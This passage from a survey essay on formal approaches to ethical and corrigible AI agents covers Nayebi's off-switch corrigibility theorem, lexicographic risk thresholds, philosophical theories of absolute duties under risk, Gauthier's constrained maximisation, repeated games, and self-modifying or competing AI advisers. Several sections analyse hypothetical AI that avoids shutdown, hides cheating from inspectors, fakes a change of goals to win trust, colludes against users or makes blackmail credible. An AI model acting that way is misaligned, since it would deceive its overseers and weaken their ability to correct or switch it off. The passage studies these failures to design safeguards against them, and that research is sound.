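Under these conditions, an agent following any optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and causes no avoidable side effects. Every optimal policy also has the highest expected task value among the policies that meet these requirements.

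The proof improves a policy by correcting one fault at a time. If a policy sometimes acts without approval, making it wait instead raises its deference score from −1 to 1, a gain of 2α₁. In the worst case, the change also turns a true message into a false one, brings the full caution penalty and lowers the task value from B to −B, for a total loss of 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The first gap condition makes the gain larger than this loss, so a policy that acts without approval can't be optimal. With the example weights, the gain is 68 and the loss is at most 67.

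The next step replaces every lie with a true sentence, which gains 44 and loses at most 23. The last step replaces any message that has side effects with one that has none, which gains at least 2.1 and loses at most 2. This last step assumes that a truthful message without side effects is always available. Switch access requires no separate step, because waiting never disables the switch in this game.

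For that reason the weights don't amount to a full lexical ranking. With the example weights, the penalty is 44 for a lie and 23 for losing the off switch completely. If the assistant had to choose between lying and losing the switch, it would give up the switch, even though switch access ranks above truthfulness. The theorem still holds because that choice never arises in the game, but it might in a real environment.

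Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria in every environment where an action lets the agent replace its own rewards with a constant more than twice as high as anything it could earn without tampering. This result doesn't apply to the five components because the off-switch game has no action that overwrites the payoff. Keeping the components separate doesn't exempt them, since they also add up to one number.

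Corrigibility is also a weak ethical constraint, because a corrigible assistant can still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the person approves whatever the assistant proposes. The assistant tells the truth, waits for approval, gets it and does harm. The theorem rules this out only if the person is vigilant, meaning that they switch the assistant off whenever going ahead has the lower expected value, and if switching off does no harm on average.

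#### When the components contain errors

In practice the assistant would have to learn its components from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure (acting without approval, lying or causing side effects) is then at most

(ε₁ + 4ε₂) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Here ε₁ measures how far the assistant falls short of the best policy, ε₂ is the largest error in its estimate of the total payoff, and the Δs are the margins in the three steps of the proof. With the example weights the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the second factor is about 11. A combined error of 0.001 allows a failure rate of up to 1.1%.

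Wider gaps give limited help because a larger weight also magnifies any error in its component. Suppose each of the four safety components can be off by e, all in the same direction, and c is still 0.1. The error in the total payoff is then more than 4α₄e, since α₄ is the smallest of the four weights, while the last margin is less than 0.1α₄. The bound therefore exceeds 160e whatever the weights, and guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% requires every component to be accurate to about 0.00006. The theorem needs a limit on the largest error in any situation, but the paper's abstract refers to mean squared error, which is an average. A limit on the largest error is much harder to establish for a learned system, which may do well on average and badly in rare cases.

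#### Many rounds

A further theorem covers assistants that act repeatedly and create copies of themselves, provided the copies inherit the same five components. Correcting a fault now may change everything that happens later, so the proof requires each margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest payoff possible in one round and γ is the discount factor. According to Nayebi, suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/2 and, for the caution margin, below 1/3 at best. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

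The actual limit on the discount factor γ is lower, at 1/9. The caution margin is less than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights all exceed the fourth. So α₄ must be greater than 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which requires γ to be below 1/9. A payoff two steps away is then worth less than about 1.2% of its face value. Clipping only the task value wouldn't raise the limit, which holds even if the task is worth nothing. The failure bound also grows with every round. At a discount factor of 0.05, it contains a factor of about 168,000 after five rounds.

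A cruder argument works better for an assistant that optimises perfectly. Suppose it can get top marks on all four safety components in every round, whatever happened earlier, and keeps those marks after a shutdown. By committing a violation, it then loses at least the smallest safety penalty and gains at most 2Bα₅/(1 − γ) in task value from then on. If γ is 0.99 and B and α₅ are both 1, the gain is at most 200. With c at 0.1, a caution weight above 2,000 is enough, provided the other safety weights are higher still. The assistant must keep its marks after a shutdown because the deference component rewards it in every round in which it waits. If those rewards stopped at shutdown, it would have a reason to avoid being shut down.

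*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself without loss of performance. It says that earlier work had not specified goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

### Tolerances and thresholds

An agent that ranks its goals strictly considers the second goal only when its best options tie exactly on the first. When the first goal is to maximise an expected value, exact ties are rare, so the lower goals hardly ever affect its choice. Researchers who build ranked agents therefore count near-ties as ties.

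Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib's 2015 lexicographic decision process ranks goals and gives each one a tolerance, called slack. A planner finds the best achievable value of the top goal and discards every action that falls short of it by more than the tolerance. It then optimises the second goal over the remaining actions, and so on down the ranking.

Small tolerances add up over time. If each decision may give up η of the top goal, the total loss can reach η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 1 per decision allows a total loss of 100. To keep the total to at most 1, each decision may give up only 0.01. Wray and colleagues build this correction into their method, so the designer can set the tolerance for the whole policy.

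The same thing happens with probabilities. An agent that accepts an extra 0.1% chance of a violation at each decision, with independent risks, has about a 1% chance of at least one violation after 10 decisions, 9.5% after 100, and 63% after 1,000.

The agent's choices also depend on what the tolerance is measured from. Suppose options A, B and C have violation risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2%, and task values of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent compares options in pairs, with a tolerance of one percentage point, it prefers B to A and C to B, because those risks are close enough for task value to decide. But it prefers A to C, because their risks differ by more than the tolerance, so its preferences form a cycle. Measuring every option against the safest one removes the cycle, since C is then ruled out and the agent picks B. However, if A becomes unavailable, B is the safest option and C is within the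 tolerance, so the agent picks C even though B and C haven't changed.

Thresholded lexicographic ordering uses a fixed standard instead. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári described this approach in 1998, and Vamplew and colleagues later developed it. For each goal except the last, the agent replaces the long-run value Q of an action with min(Q, C), where C is a threshold. Anything above the threshold counts as equal to it, so the next goal decides. Take a threshold of −0.01 on the ethical term, which tolerates a 1% chance of one violation:

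| Action | Ethical value Q | min(Q, C) | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | −0.01 | 10 |
| Slightly risky | −0.009 | −0.01 | 60 |
| Very risky | −0.05 | −0.05 | 100 |

The first two actions tie on ethics, so the agent picks the slightly risky one for its higher task value. It would not pick the very risky action however high that action's task value was.

The clipping has no effect when every option falls below the threshold. Given a choice between a 5% risk with a task value of 10 and a 5.1% risk with a task value of 1,000, the agent takes the first. An agent with a tolerance of one percentage point would take the second. A threshold therefore makes an agent lenient when safe options exist and extremely strict when none do, while a tolerance is equally strict in both cases.

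### Absolute constraints under risk

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked how an absolute duty applies to uncertain acts. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with lexical priorities risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, being absurdly demanding, or producing paradoxes.

A theory that forbids only acts certain to violate a duty is irrelevant, because hardly any act is certain to do so, while a theory that forbids every act with some chance of a violation is absurdly demanding. Giving violations an infinite negative value makes every act with any risk of one equally bad in expectation, so driving carefully comes out no better than deliberate murder. A lexical ranking places careful driving above murder, but it always demands the smallest available risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes the philosopher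 Shelly Kagan's picture of people huddled in a corner, afraid to breathe too loudly in case they raise the chance of killing someone.

A natural solution is a cutoff, so that duties forbid only risks above a certain size. Jackson and Smith showed in 2006 that a cutoff can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. In their case, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting the skier will prevent it. Shooting is permissible if the skier means to kill the ten, and absolutely wrong if the skier is innocent. If the cutoff is a 5% chance of innocence and this skier has a 4% chance, you may shoot. Now suppose a second skier threatens another ten people in the same way and has an independent 4% chance of innocence. Taken alone, shooting the second skier is also permissible. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so you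 may not shoot both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that constraints protect individuals, so the cutoff should apply to the risk each person faces. Each skier's risk is below 5%, so the paradox disappears. But this version would also permit an act that gives each of a million innocent people a 4% chance of death, which would kill 40,000 of them on average.

Others would count risks over a whole lifetime. If the lifetime limit is a 1% chance of killing somebody, and each car journey carries a one-in-a-million chance, a driver reaches the limit after about 10,000 journeys. The driver is then forbidden to drive again, even though the next journey is as safe as the first.

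### What it costs to ignore small probabilities

Some defenders of absolute duties think an agent should ignore improbable possibilities. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Barrington discusses the paper's method, in which the agent drops any possibility too improbable compared with the most likely one, then applies the ranking to the rest. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach distinguishes several kinds of non-consequentialist theory and proves possibility and impossibility results about them, which suggests that a problem for one kind need not affect the others.

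Barrington finds four problems with ignoring small probabilities. The first is that the verdict depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Suppose we ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3%, and a commander wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing 100 civilians. The commander may not run the test. A second commander has an identical missile, but if it goes astray it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people in it and the other with 101. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.2%, so the second commander ignores both and may run the test. Dividing the possibilities finely enough would let a commander ignore any risk, however large.

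The agent also stops caring about differences between small risks. Suppose a doctor may ignore any chance below one in 500,000 of killing a patient. An ordinary dose of a vaccine kills one patient in 100 million. Adding a chemical turns it pink, for no benefit, and makes it 100 times deadlier, but the risk is still below the cutoff, so the doctor has no preference between the two doses. One could lower the cutoff to between the two risks, but then an even safer dose might become available, and the cutoff would have to fall again. Both original doses would then be above it, and the doctor would again have no preference between them.

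For the same reason, the agent ignores how bad an improbable outcome would be. Barrington imagines a car wired to launch the world's nuclear weapons if it crashes. If the chance of a crash is small enough to ignore, the agent is as willing to drive this car as any other.

The last problem is that the cutoff also affects decisions unrelated to the duty. You have promised not to play the trumpet when your housemate is at home, which happens on one random night a year. With a cutoff of 1/350, you may ignore that possibility and play. A rich friend then offers you a bet in which you win a billion dollars if your housemate is at home tonight and pay one cent if not. Because you treat the probability of winning as zero, you turn the bet down.

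These examples seem decisive against deleting possibilities before working out expected values. They don't count against every use of a cutoff, because an agent can apply one to acts instead.

### Filtering acts

Barrington's own theory, Filtered Maximization, keeps every possibility in the calculation. It gives each outcome a "duty value", which measures how badly the outcome violates the agent's duties. The agent works out the expected duty value of each act and discards any act whose value is below a fixed limit. From the rest, it chooses the act with the highest overall expected value, which counts violations alongside everything else.

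In Barrington's example, killing a person has a duty value of −10 million, breaking a promise has a duty value of −10,000, and the limit is −1,000. The filter therefore removes any act with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing two, or more than a 1 in 10 chance of breaking a promise. A drive to work with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone has an expected duty value of −10, so it passes. The agent then drives if getting to work is worth more than 10.

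This approach avoids the four problems. Dividing a possibility into smaller ones doesn't change the expected duty value. The doctor prefers the safer vaccine because its overall expected value is higher. The nuclear car fails the filter because a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected duty value of −80 billion. The billion-dollar bet keeps its full value.

Barrington compares the theory with a rival from Lazar and Lee-Stronach that keeps a single payoff and caps the total value of ordinary goods. If a killing counts for −10 million and all other goods together can never be worth more than 1,000, no benefit can justify more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing. This agent does maximise expected value, and its cutoff is the break-even probability. Barrington objects that the rival can't handle several ranks of duty, since each rank below the top needs its own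 cap. For example, once a charity has saved five million lives, the value of lives saved is so near its cap that saving one more is worth less than a dollar. The objection has little force when there is only one rank of duty, though additional ordinary goods still lose value as their total nears the cap.

Filtered Maximization is not expected-value maximisation. Barrington says it satisfies Continuity, because the agent accepts some risks of a violation and refuses others. It does satisfy a weaker form of the axiom, but the stronger form requires a gamble exactly as good as the middle outcome. There may be no such gamble, because an act that is very attractive just inside the risk limit becomes unacceptable just outside it.

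The theory also violates Independence, as a case in *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) illustrates. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, but he may take a 1% risk of killing if the benefits are large enough. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't pull it. If an empty chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, he would have to refrain, because no number of lives could justify a certain killing. If he knew it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten her. But he doesn't know, so he faces an acceptable 1% risk of killing her with many lives at stake, and he should pull the trigger.

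Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this, because the benefit is possible without the duty applying only while Ronnie is uncertain. But accepting it awkwardly gives Ronnie a reason not to look into the chamber first. If he looked, he would never pull the trigger, and the other people would die whenever the chamber was loaded.

### Splitting a risk into many acts

Barrington leaves open what Filtered Maximization should do when every available act fails the filter. *Absolutist AI* uses a simpler theory that does answer this question. The agent rounds each act's expected duty value to the nearest multiple of some number, picks the act with the best rounded value, and breaks ties by ordinary expected value. Small risks round to zero. If two acts both carry serious risks and one is very slightly riskier but would cure billions of headaches, they will almost always round to the same number,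 so the agent will choose the one that cures the headaches. If the two acts fall on either side of a rounding boundary, however, the tiny difference in risk outweighs any benefit.

Neither filtering nor rounding solves Jackson and Smith's problem, because both judge acts one at a time. An agent forbidden to do something certain to kill could instead divide the killing into a series of acts, each with a small enough chance of causing death to be permitted. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent takes more risks, so that later acts are judged more strictly. The agent then needs a record of the risks it has taken, much like the running total that Jiang and colleagues add to the state. It also faces a version of the driver's problem, because its earlier risks rule out acts that would otherwise be safe enough to permit.

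Barrington argues that such constraints should be built into AI systems even if the correct theory of ethics has no absolute duties. If a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely that something has gone wrong with its goals than that the killing is what we want. We would therefore lose little by banning such acts.

One way to train the system is to punish it for the risks it takes, whatever the result. It would lose reward for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient recovers. This system could still be maximising expected reward, because the reward depends on the risk of the act. The other way is to train two modules, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks those with unacceptable risks. The vetoer must be very reliable, because the maximiser will learn to propose any high-reward act that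 gets past it.

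## Deriving moral constraint from reason or self-interest

Penalties and rankings both need someone to decide what is forbidden and write it into the agent's goals. Some philosophers have hoped to avoid this step by arguing that an agent with no moral goals would still have reason to keep its agreements and respect other people, either because doing so serves its interests or because a rational agent would otherwise contradict itself. Proving either claim would make it unnecessary to write the constraints into the agent's goals.

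### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Two traders agree to exchange goods by post. Each can send what it promised or send an empty box. Whatever the other does, each trader does better by sending an empty box, but both do better if they both keep the agreement than if they both break it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An expected-value maximiser that plays it once, with no later consequences, sends an empty box.

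In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a self-interested agent should nevertheless become the sort of agent that sends the goods. As Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*, recounts, Gauthier begins with a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* called the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever that pays. Gauthier's answer compares two kinds of agent:

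- A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever has the highest expected payoff for itself, given what it expects others to do.
- A *constrained maximiser* keeps its side of a mutually beneficial agreement if it expects its partner to do the same. With anyone else, it acts like a straightforward maximiser.

If everyone could see what kind of agent the others were, constrained maximisers would trade with one another and nobody would trade with the rest. Gauthier assumes only that people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Whether constraint benefits an agent then depends on how often people judge correctly.

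Let the payoff be 1 for cheating an honest partner, c when both traders keep the agreement, n when neither does, and 0 for being cheated, where 0 < n < c < 1. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, it misjudges its partner and is cheated with probability q.

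Every agent gets n by default. A constrained maximiser gains c − n whenever it meets and recognises another of its kind, and loses n whenever a cheat fools it, so its expected payoff is

n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − n whenever it fools a constrained one, so its expected payoff is

n + rq(1 − n).

The first exceeds the second when

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n / [r(c − n)].

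Gauthier's illustration sets n at 1/3 and c at 2/3, which reduces the right-hand side to 1 + 1/r:

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

If constrained maximisers cooperate successfully in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and are cheated in one-fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximisers, the ratio of the two rates is 3.33. In a population divided evenly between the two types, constrained maximisers have an expected payoff of 0.411, against 0.400 for straightforward maximisers.

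### Imitators, populations and single acts

That narrow margin disappears if one agent is slightly better than average at looking honest. With these numbers, a straightforward maximiser who fools its partners 23.4% of the time, instead of 20%, does better than the constrained maximisers. An agent indistinguishable from a constrained maximiser does better whatever the payoffs, because p and q are then equal and the right-hand side of the condition is always above 1.

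Gauthier replies that constrained maximisers profit from spotting cheats, so they have reason to get better at it. That may be enough among people, who are roughly equal at disguise and detection. It gives no assurance about an agent that is much better at disguise than its partners are at detection, so the result has conditional success but not any-power success.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) adds the possibility of accidental exploitation to Gauthier's model but still finds the argument defective. It may apply only to a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers, because the formula treats r, the proportion of constrained maximisers, as fixed. If everyone were rationally choosing a disposition, r would change. At a ratio of 3.33, constraint is advantageous only when more than 43% of the population are already constrained. Above that level more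 agents have reason to adopt constraint, and below it the constrained have reason to abandon it. In a population of pure cheats, a lone constrained maximiser does worse than its neighbours.

Choosing a disposition is also different from choosing an act. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to treat similarly disposed agents morally, because having it brings the best results one can get in practice. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

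Even if it is rational to adopt an honest disposition, it doesn't automatically follow that each honest act is rational. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to kill your children unless you open the safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on you. It is rational to take the drug even though what you do under its influence is irrational. By the same reasoning, an honest disposition could be worth having even though each honest act is a mistake, since a trader who has already received the other's goods still gets a higher payoff by sending an empty box.

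Gauthier replied that we should judge dispositions by their payoffs, and acts by whether they express a rational disposition. In the 1990s he narrowed this, so that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent ends up better off than if it had never adopted the plan. An honest trader passes this test, because there would have been no trade without the plan. Someone who carries out a threat at a loss usually fails it. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped describing cooperation as constrained maximisation.

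None of these replies shows that an expected-value maximiser would adopt constraints. An agent that picks each act by its expected payoff sends the empty box. Gauthier's argument can establish at most that this agent would gain by becoming a different kind of agent, if it could.

### Playing again

Traders who will meet again need no special disposition to be honest. Suppose that in each round a trader gets 5 for cheating an honest partner, 3 if both are honest, 1 if both cheat, and 0 if it alone is honest. Game theorists label these payoffs T, R, P and S. Suppose also that each trader stays honest until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round.

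With a discount factor of γ, permanent honesty is worth R/(1 − γ). Cheating now is worth T + γP/(1 − γ), because it brings one good round and then mutual cheating. Honesty is at least as good when

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. If γ is 0.6, honesty is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. If γ is 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. Like the freight program that stood to lose its licence, these traders are ordinary expected-value maximisers that stay honest when they give enough weight to later payoffs.

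The argument shows only that patient agents can sustain honesty. If each trader expects the other to cheat in every round, neither gains by being honest, so permanent cheating is an equilibrium however patient they are. More generally, the folk theorem implies that if the players in a repeated two-player game are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome, provided each player gets more than the minimum the other could hold it to.

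Some of these equilibria are exploitative. Suppose the first trader is honest in every round while the second cheats in every other round, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent cheating by both. The first trader averages 1.5 a round and the second averages 4. The first trader accepts this because permanent cheating would give it only 1 a round. The pattern is an equilibrium for any discount factor γ above about 0.85. Letting γ approach 1 therefore enlarges the set of outcomes that can last, rather than selecting the fair one.

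Cooperation is not necessarily ethical. Two firms that keep a price-fixing agreement are cooperating in the theorem's sense, but they do so at their customers' expense.

The calculation also assumes that a trader always notices when its partner cheats. If it notices with probability d, honesty requires d to be at least (1 − γ)/γ with the payoffs above. At a discount factor of 0.9, the trader must notice at least one in nine instances of cheating. An agent that can hide more than eight-ninths of its cheating has no reason to stop, like the freight program once it could evade inspectors.

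Power has a similar effect. A strong party may lose little when cooperation breaks down, so its P is close to its R. If the stronger trader gets 2.9 a round after a breakdown, the required discount factor rises to 2/2.1, or about 0.95. If it gets 3 or more, no discount factor below 1 is enough. If it can permanently disable its partner with a single move, the partner cannot punish it in a later round.

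Gauthier's argument has the same limit, because it gives an agent reason to restrain itself only towards those who have something to offer. Neither argument protects animals, people not yet born, or anyone too weak to help or retaliate, unless some stronger party happens to care about them.

### An agent that changes its own goals

A person can't simply decide to have an honest disposition, but a program might be able to rewrite its own utility function. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a self-interested machine would sometimes do so. In their opening story, programmers may switch off a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it gives their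 wishes half the weight in its utility function, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switch it off.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent's best course of action may include changing its own payoff, even if it knows the best behaviour under the new payoff and could presumably behave that way without the change. Other agents respond to the payoff they observe, so an agent that only acts as if its payoff had changed doesn't get the benefit.

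They describe three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases. The agent must expect to do better, by its present payoff, if it changes. It must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its payoff at least in part. Because of the third condition, the result depends on how well the agent can deceive others. Suppose the machine could make 100 paperclips if it pretended to change and people believed it, 50 if it really changed, and none if people caught it pretending. Really changing is then better only if the chance of being caught is above one half.

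Unlike the threat of punishment in a repeated game, a real change to the machine's payoff can outlast the pressure that produced it. In the story, the machine later becomes powerful enough to do whatever it likes to humanity, but by then it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips. The change has to happen before the machine gains that power. Miller and colleagues say that a machine which quickly became the most powerful agent in its environment would probably never change its payoff, since it wouldn't need anyone's trust.

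Reputation could make some of these changes unnecessary, as in the repeated game. But Miller and colleagues point out that an agent able to rewrite itself has less to lose by ruining its reputation. It can cheat a partner publicly and then win back trust by giving itself a strong aversion to cheating. Other agents will anticipate this and rely less on its reputation. They may also treat an agent's failure to make itself honest as a sign of dishonesty.

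But social pressure doesn't always favour honesty. In one of their examples, a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell. A machine known to be unable to lie will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one. If the machine loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 1 when the fields are raided, an honest machine loses 5 on average, while a machine known to lie loses 1.

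Other profitable changes are plainly not moral. When two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that changes itself to hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, unless its partner has made the same change. A machine might also change itself to make its blackmail threats more credible.

One change of goals can also lead to another. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each gives half its weight to the other's goal. They then meet a third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If peace would bring enough extra thumbtacks, both agree. The paperclip maximiser has then accepted two changes, each an improvement by its payoff at the time, and ended up opposed to paperclips. A concern for human welfare could disappear in the same way. The machine can guard against this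 by refusing any change that its original payoff would rank as worse, but this makes it harder for its new allies to trust it.

Miller and colleagues also consider the limiting case of a "hyper-competitive" environment, where many machines with the same technology compete for scarce resources, slightly less competitive machines die, and nobody manages to coordinate. If machines whose payoffs are better suited to influencing their peers get more resources, the survivors will devote nearly all the weight in their payoffs to that purpose. They may even converge on a single payoff, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. That payoff would suit survival among rival machines and give people no special place. Miller and colleagues offer informal arguments, not theorems, and conclude that nothing in them weakens the case for worrying about advanced AI.

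### Competition between misaligned advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove theorems about a setting in which self-interested AI systems can only advise. A user must choose an action without knowing some relevant fact. Several AI providers know more than she does, but each has its own utility function, which depends on what she does. Every provider first commits to a rule for how its system will converse. The user sees all the rules, talks to the systems and then acts.

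The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, perhaps shifted by a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. No single provider has to share the user's goals. Suppose a doctor is advised by systems from two drug companies. Each system's utility is higher if the patient recovers, but it also rises by 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own company's drug and falls by 0.2 when she prescribes the rival's. The biases cancel in the average, so ε is zero.

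Let V be the expected utility the user would get from a single, perfectly aligned adviser. The first theorem guarantees her at least V − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium, which is a situation where no provider can gain by changing its rule alone. The proof considers what would happen if one provider switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use:

1. The user could ignore all the other providers, so she would get at least V.
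2. In equilibrium, the provider would not gain by switching.
3. The outcome of a switch is the same whichever provider makes it, so we can average step 2 over all the providers, using the weights from the assumption. The average of their utilities is therefore at least as high in equilibrium as it would be after a switch.
4. That average differs from the user's own utility by at most ε, apart from the constant, both in equilibrium and after the switch. She therefore gets at least V − 2ε in equilibrium.

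Step 3 needs an extra condition, which holds if an aligned adviser could teach the user exactly which action is best for her. A second theorem covers users who learn the value of each action only approximately and who choose better actions more often but not always. The guarantee is then V − 2ε − δ, where V is what such a user would get from a single adviser following the reference rule, and δ is an upper bound on how much the outcome depends on which provider switches.

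The bound on δ can be weak. In Collina and colleagues' model, a sharpness parameter governs how strongly the user favours better actions. With two actions and a sharpness of 10, she loses at most 0.07 on a utility scale from 0 to 1 by not always choosing the action she thinks better. But if her estimates can be wrong by 0.01, δ may be as high as 0.49. The bound falls to 0.04 if the error is at most 0.001. In a third version, the user tests every provider and then deals only with the best one. Collina and colleagues show, without further assumptions about the information each side has, that she does nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser.

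Unlike the folk theorem, the guarantee covers every equilibrium of the game. But it is based only on what each provider would gain by switching alone, so it doesn't rule out a group of them coordinating against the user. If the same providers compete year after year, folk-theorem reasoning also applies to them and could support collusion.

Shared biases are another problem. If both companies' systems also gain 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug, that bias doesn't cancel. The best constant shift leaves ε at 0.1, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.2.

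To test the assumption, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for a human's values, then under 100 rephrasings of it. The best weighted average of the rephrasings' judgments agreed with the original's much more closely than those of any single rephrasing did. They found the same pattern with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls. Rephrasings of one prompt are a favourable case, since many of their errors are probably random and cancel out. The polling data are a harder test because the models' answers were not produced by altering the human ones.

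The theorem doesn't derive ethics from self-interest alone, because any ethics in the outcome comes from the user. A doctor who wants to help her patients gets good advice, but so does a user who wants to forge customs forms, if her wishes lie within the range of the providers' utilities.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

The rationalist route doesn't depend on anyone being able to punish or reward the agent. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept a moral principle, on pain of self-contradiction. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, sets out the main steps, which run roughly as follows:

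1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, by my own standard of goodness.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. Every other agent who acts for purposes has the same right.

The conclusion is the principle of generic consistency, which requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own. The argument does not require the agent to hold any moral beliefs at the start. A paperclip maximiser seems to satisfy step 1, and like most agents it needs some freedom to pursue its purpose.

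The step from 4 to 5 is the hardest to defend, because an agent can regard something as necessary without claiming a right to it. If two castaways have one flask of water and each needs it to survive, each may try to take it without believing that the other is obliged to hand it over. An agent that claims no right in step 5 has none to extend to others in step 6. An expected-value maximiser can stop at step 4, since it can give its own freedom a very high instrumental value without any concept of a right.

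Gewirth tried to answer both sceptics who deny that rights exist and amoralists who claim rights only for themselves. Philosophers remain divided about whether he succeeded. Kornai quotes the critic Kai Nielsen, who thinks the argument must go wrong somewhere and that the task is to find out where. Another critic, E. J. Bond, objects that Gewirth turns wickedness into an intellectual failing. Kornai welcomes that consequence because it would make more competent machines better behaved.

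Kornai proposes turning Gewirth's argument into a formal proof that a computer can check. No machine, however intelligent, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and Kornai hopes to bind machines to a moral principle in the same way. He estimates that safety requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, whereas published mathematics and physics contain at least one serious error per million papers. He therefore wants a short proof that relies on as little logical machinery as possible. Gewirth's full argument is 380 pages long, and a condensed version is 60. For comparison, two people took two weeks to write a 350-line computer-checked proof of a basic theorem about finite groups.

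David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller have since formalised a version of Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs. A formal check can show that the conclusion follows from the premises as encoded, but not that every agent must accept those premises. The dispute about step 5 therefore becomes a dispute about which axioms to include.

Even a flawless proof might not affect what a machine does. The impossibility of squaring the circle with ruler and compass limits what anyone can construct, whereas Gewirth's result would limit only what an agent can consistently believe. Kornai concedes that contradiction is a fairly mild pain and that people live with it all the time. He tentatively proposes a second theorem, which nobody has proved, that any system of logic more powerful than one that proves Gewirth's principle must also prove it. Machines that reject the principle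 would then be at an evolutionary disadvantage, and those that accept it could restrain them. But a machine could prove the principle as an exercise in logic and still choose its acts by expected payoff.

Kornai also worries that a machine might accept the principle but fail to recognise humans as agents it covers. People have often excused cruelty by declaring their victims less than human, and they rarely think about the freedom of fish.

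### Petersen's argument from learning a goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts by arguing that designers can't fully specify even a goal as mundane as making paperclips. They would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips made when no paper is left for them to hold. A machine given such a goal will therefore have to work out for itself what the goal is.

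It isn't obvious how a machine could learn its final goal. If it revises that goal to meet some further standard, the standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If there is no further standard, the revision is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is for the machine to aim at coherence, which means fitting its possible goals and its beliefs about the world together with as little conflict as possible. Coherence is definite enough to guide revision, but too formal to count as a goal in itself.

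Coherent goals are not necessarily ethical. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's point that a perfectly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering. In the rest of the argument, Petersen therefore tries to widen the set of goals that the machine has to make coherent.

The first extension is to the future. Petersen borrows the case of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. To save a little money on anaesthetic, she books painful surgery for a Tuesday, knowing that she will then be horrified and try to cancel. She would have to hire thugs to drag her to the appointment. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its later selves when it plans, and because software can be copied and altered, there is no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants.

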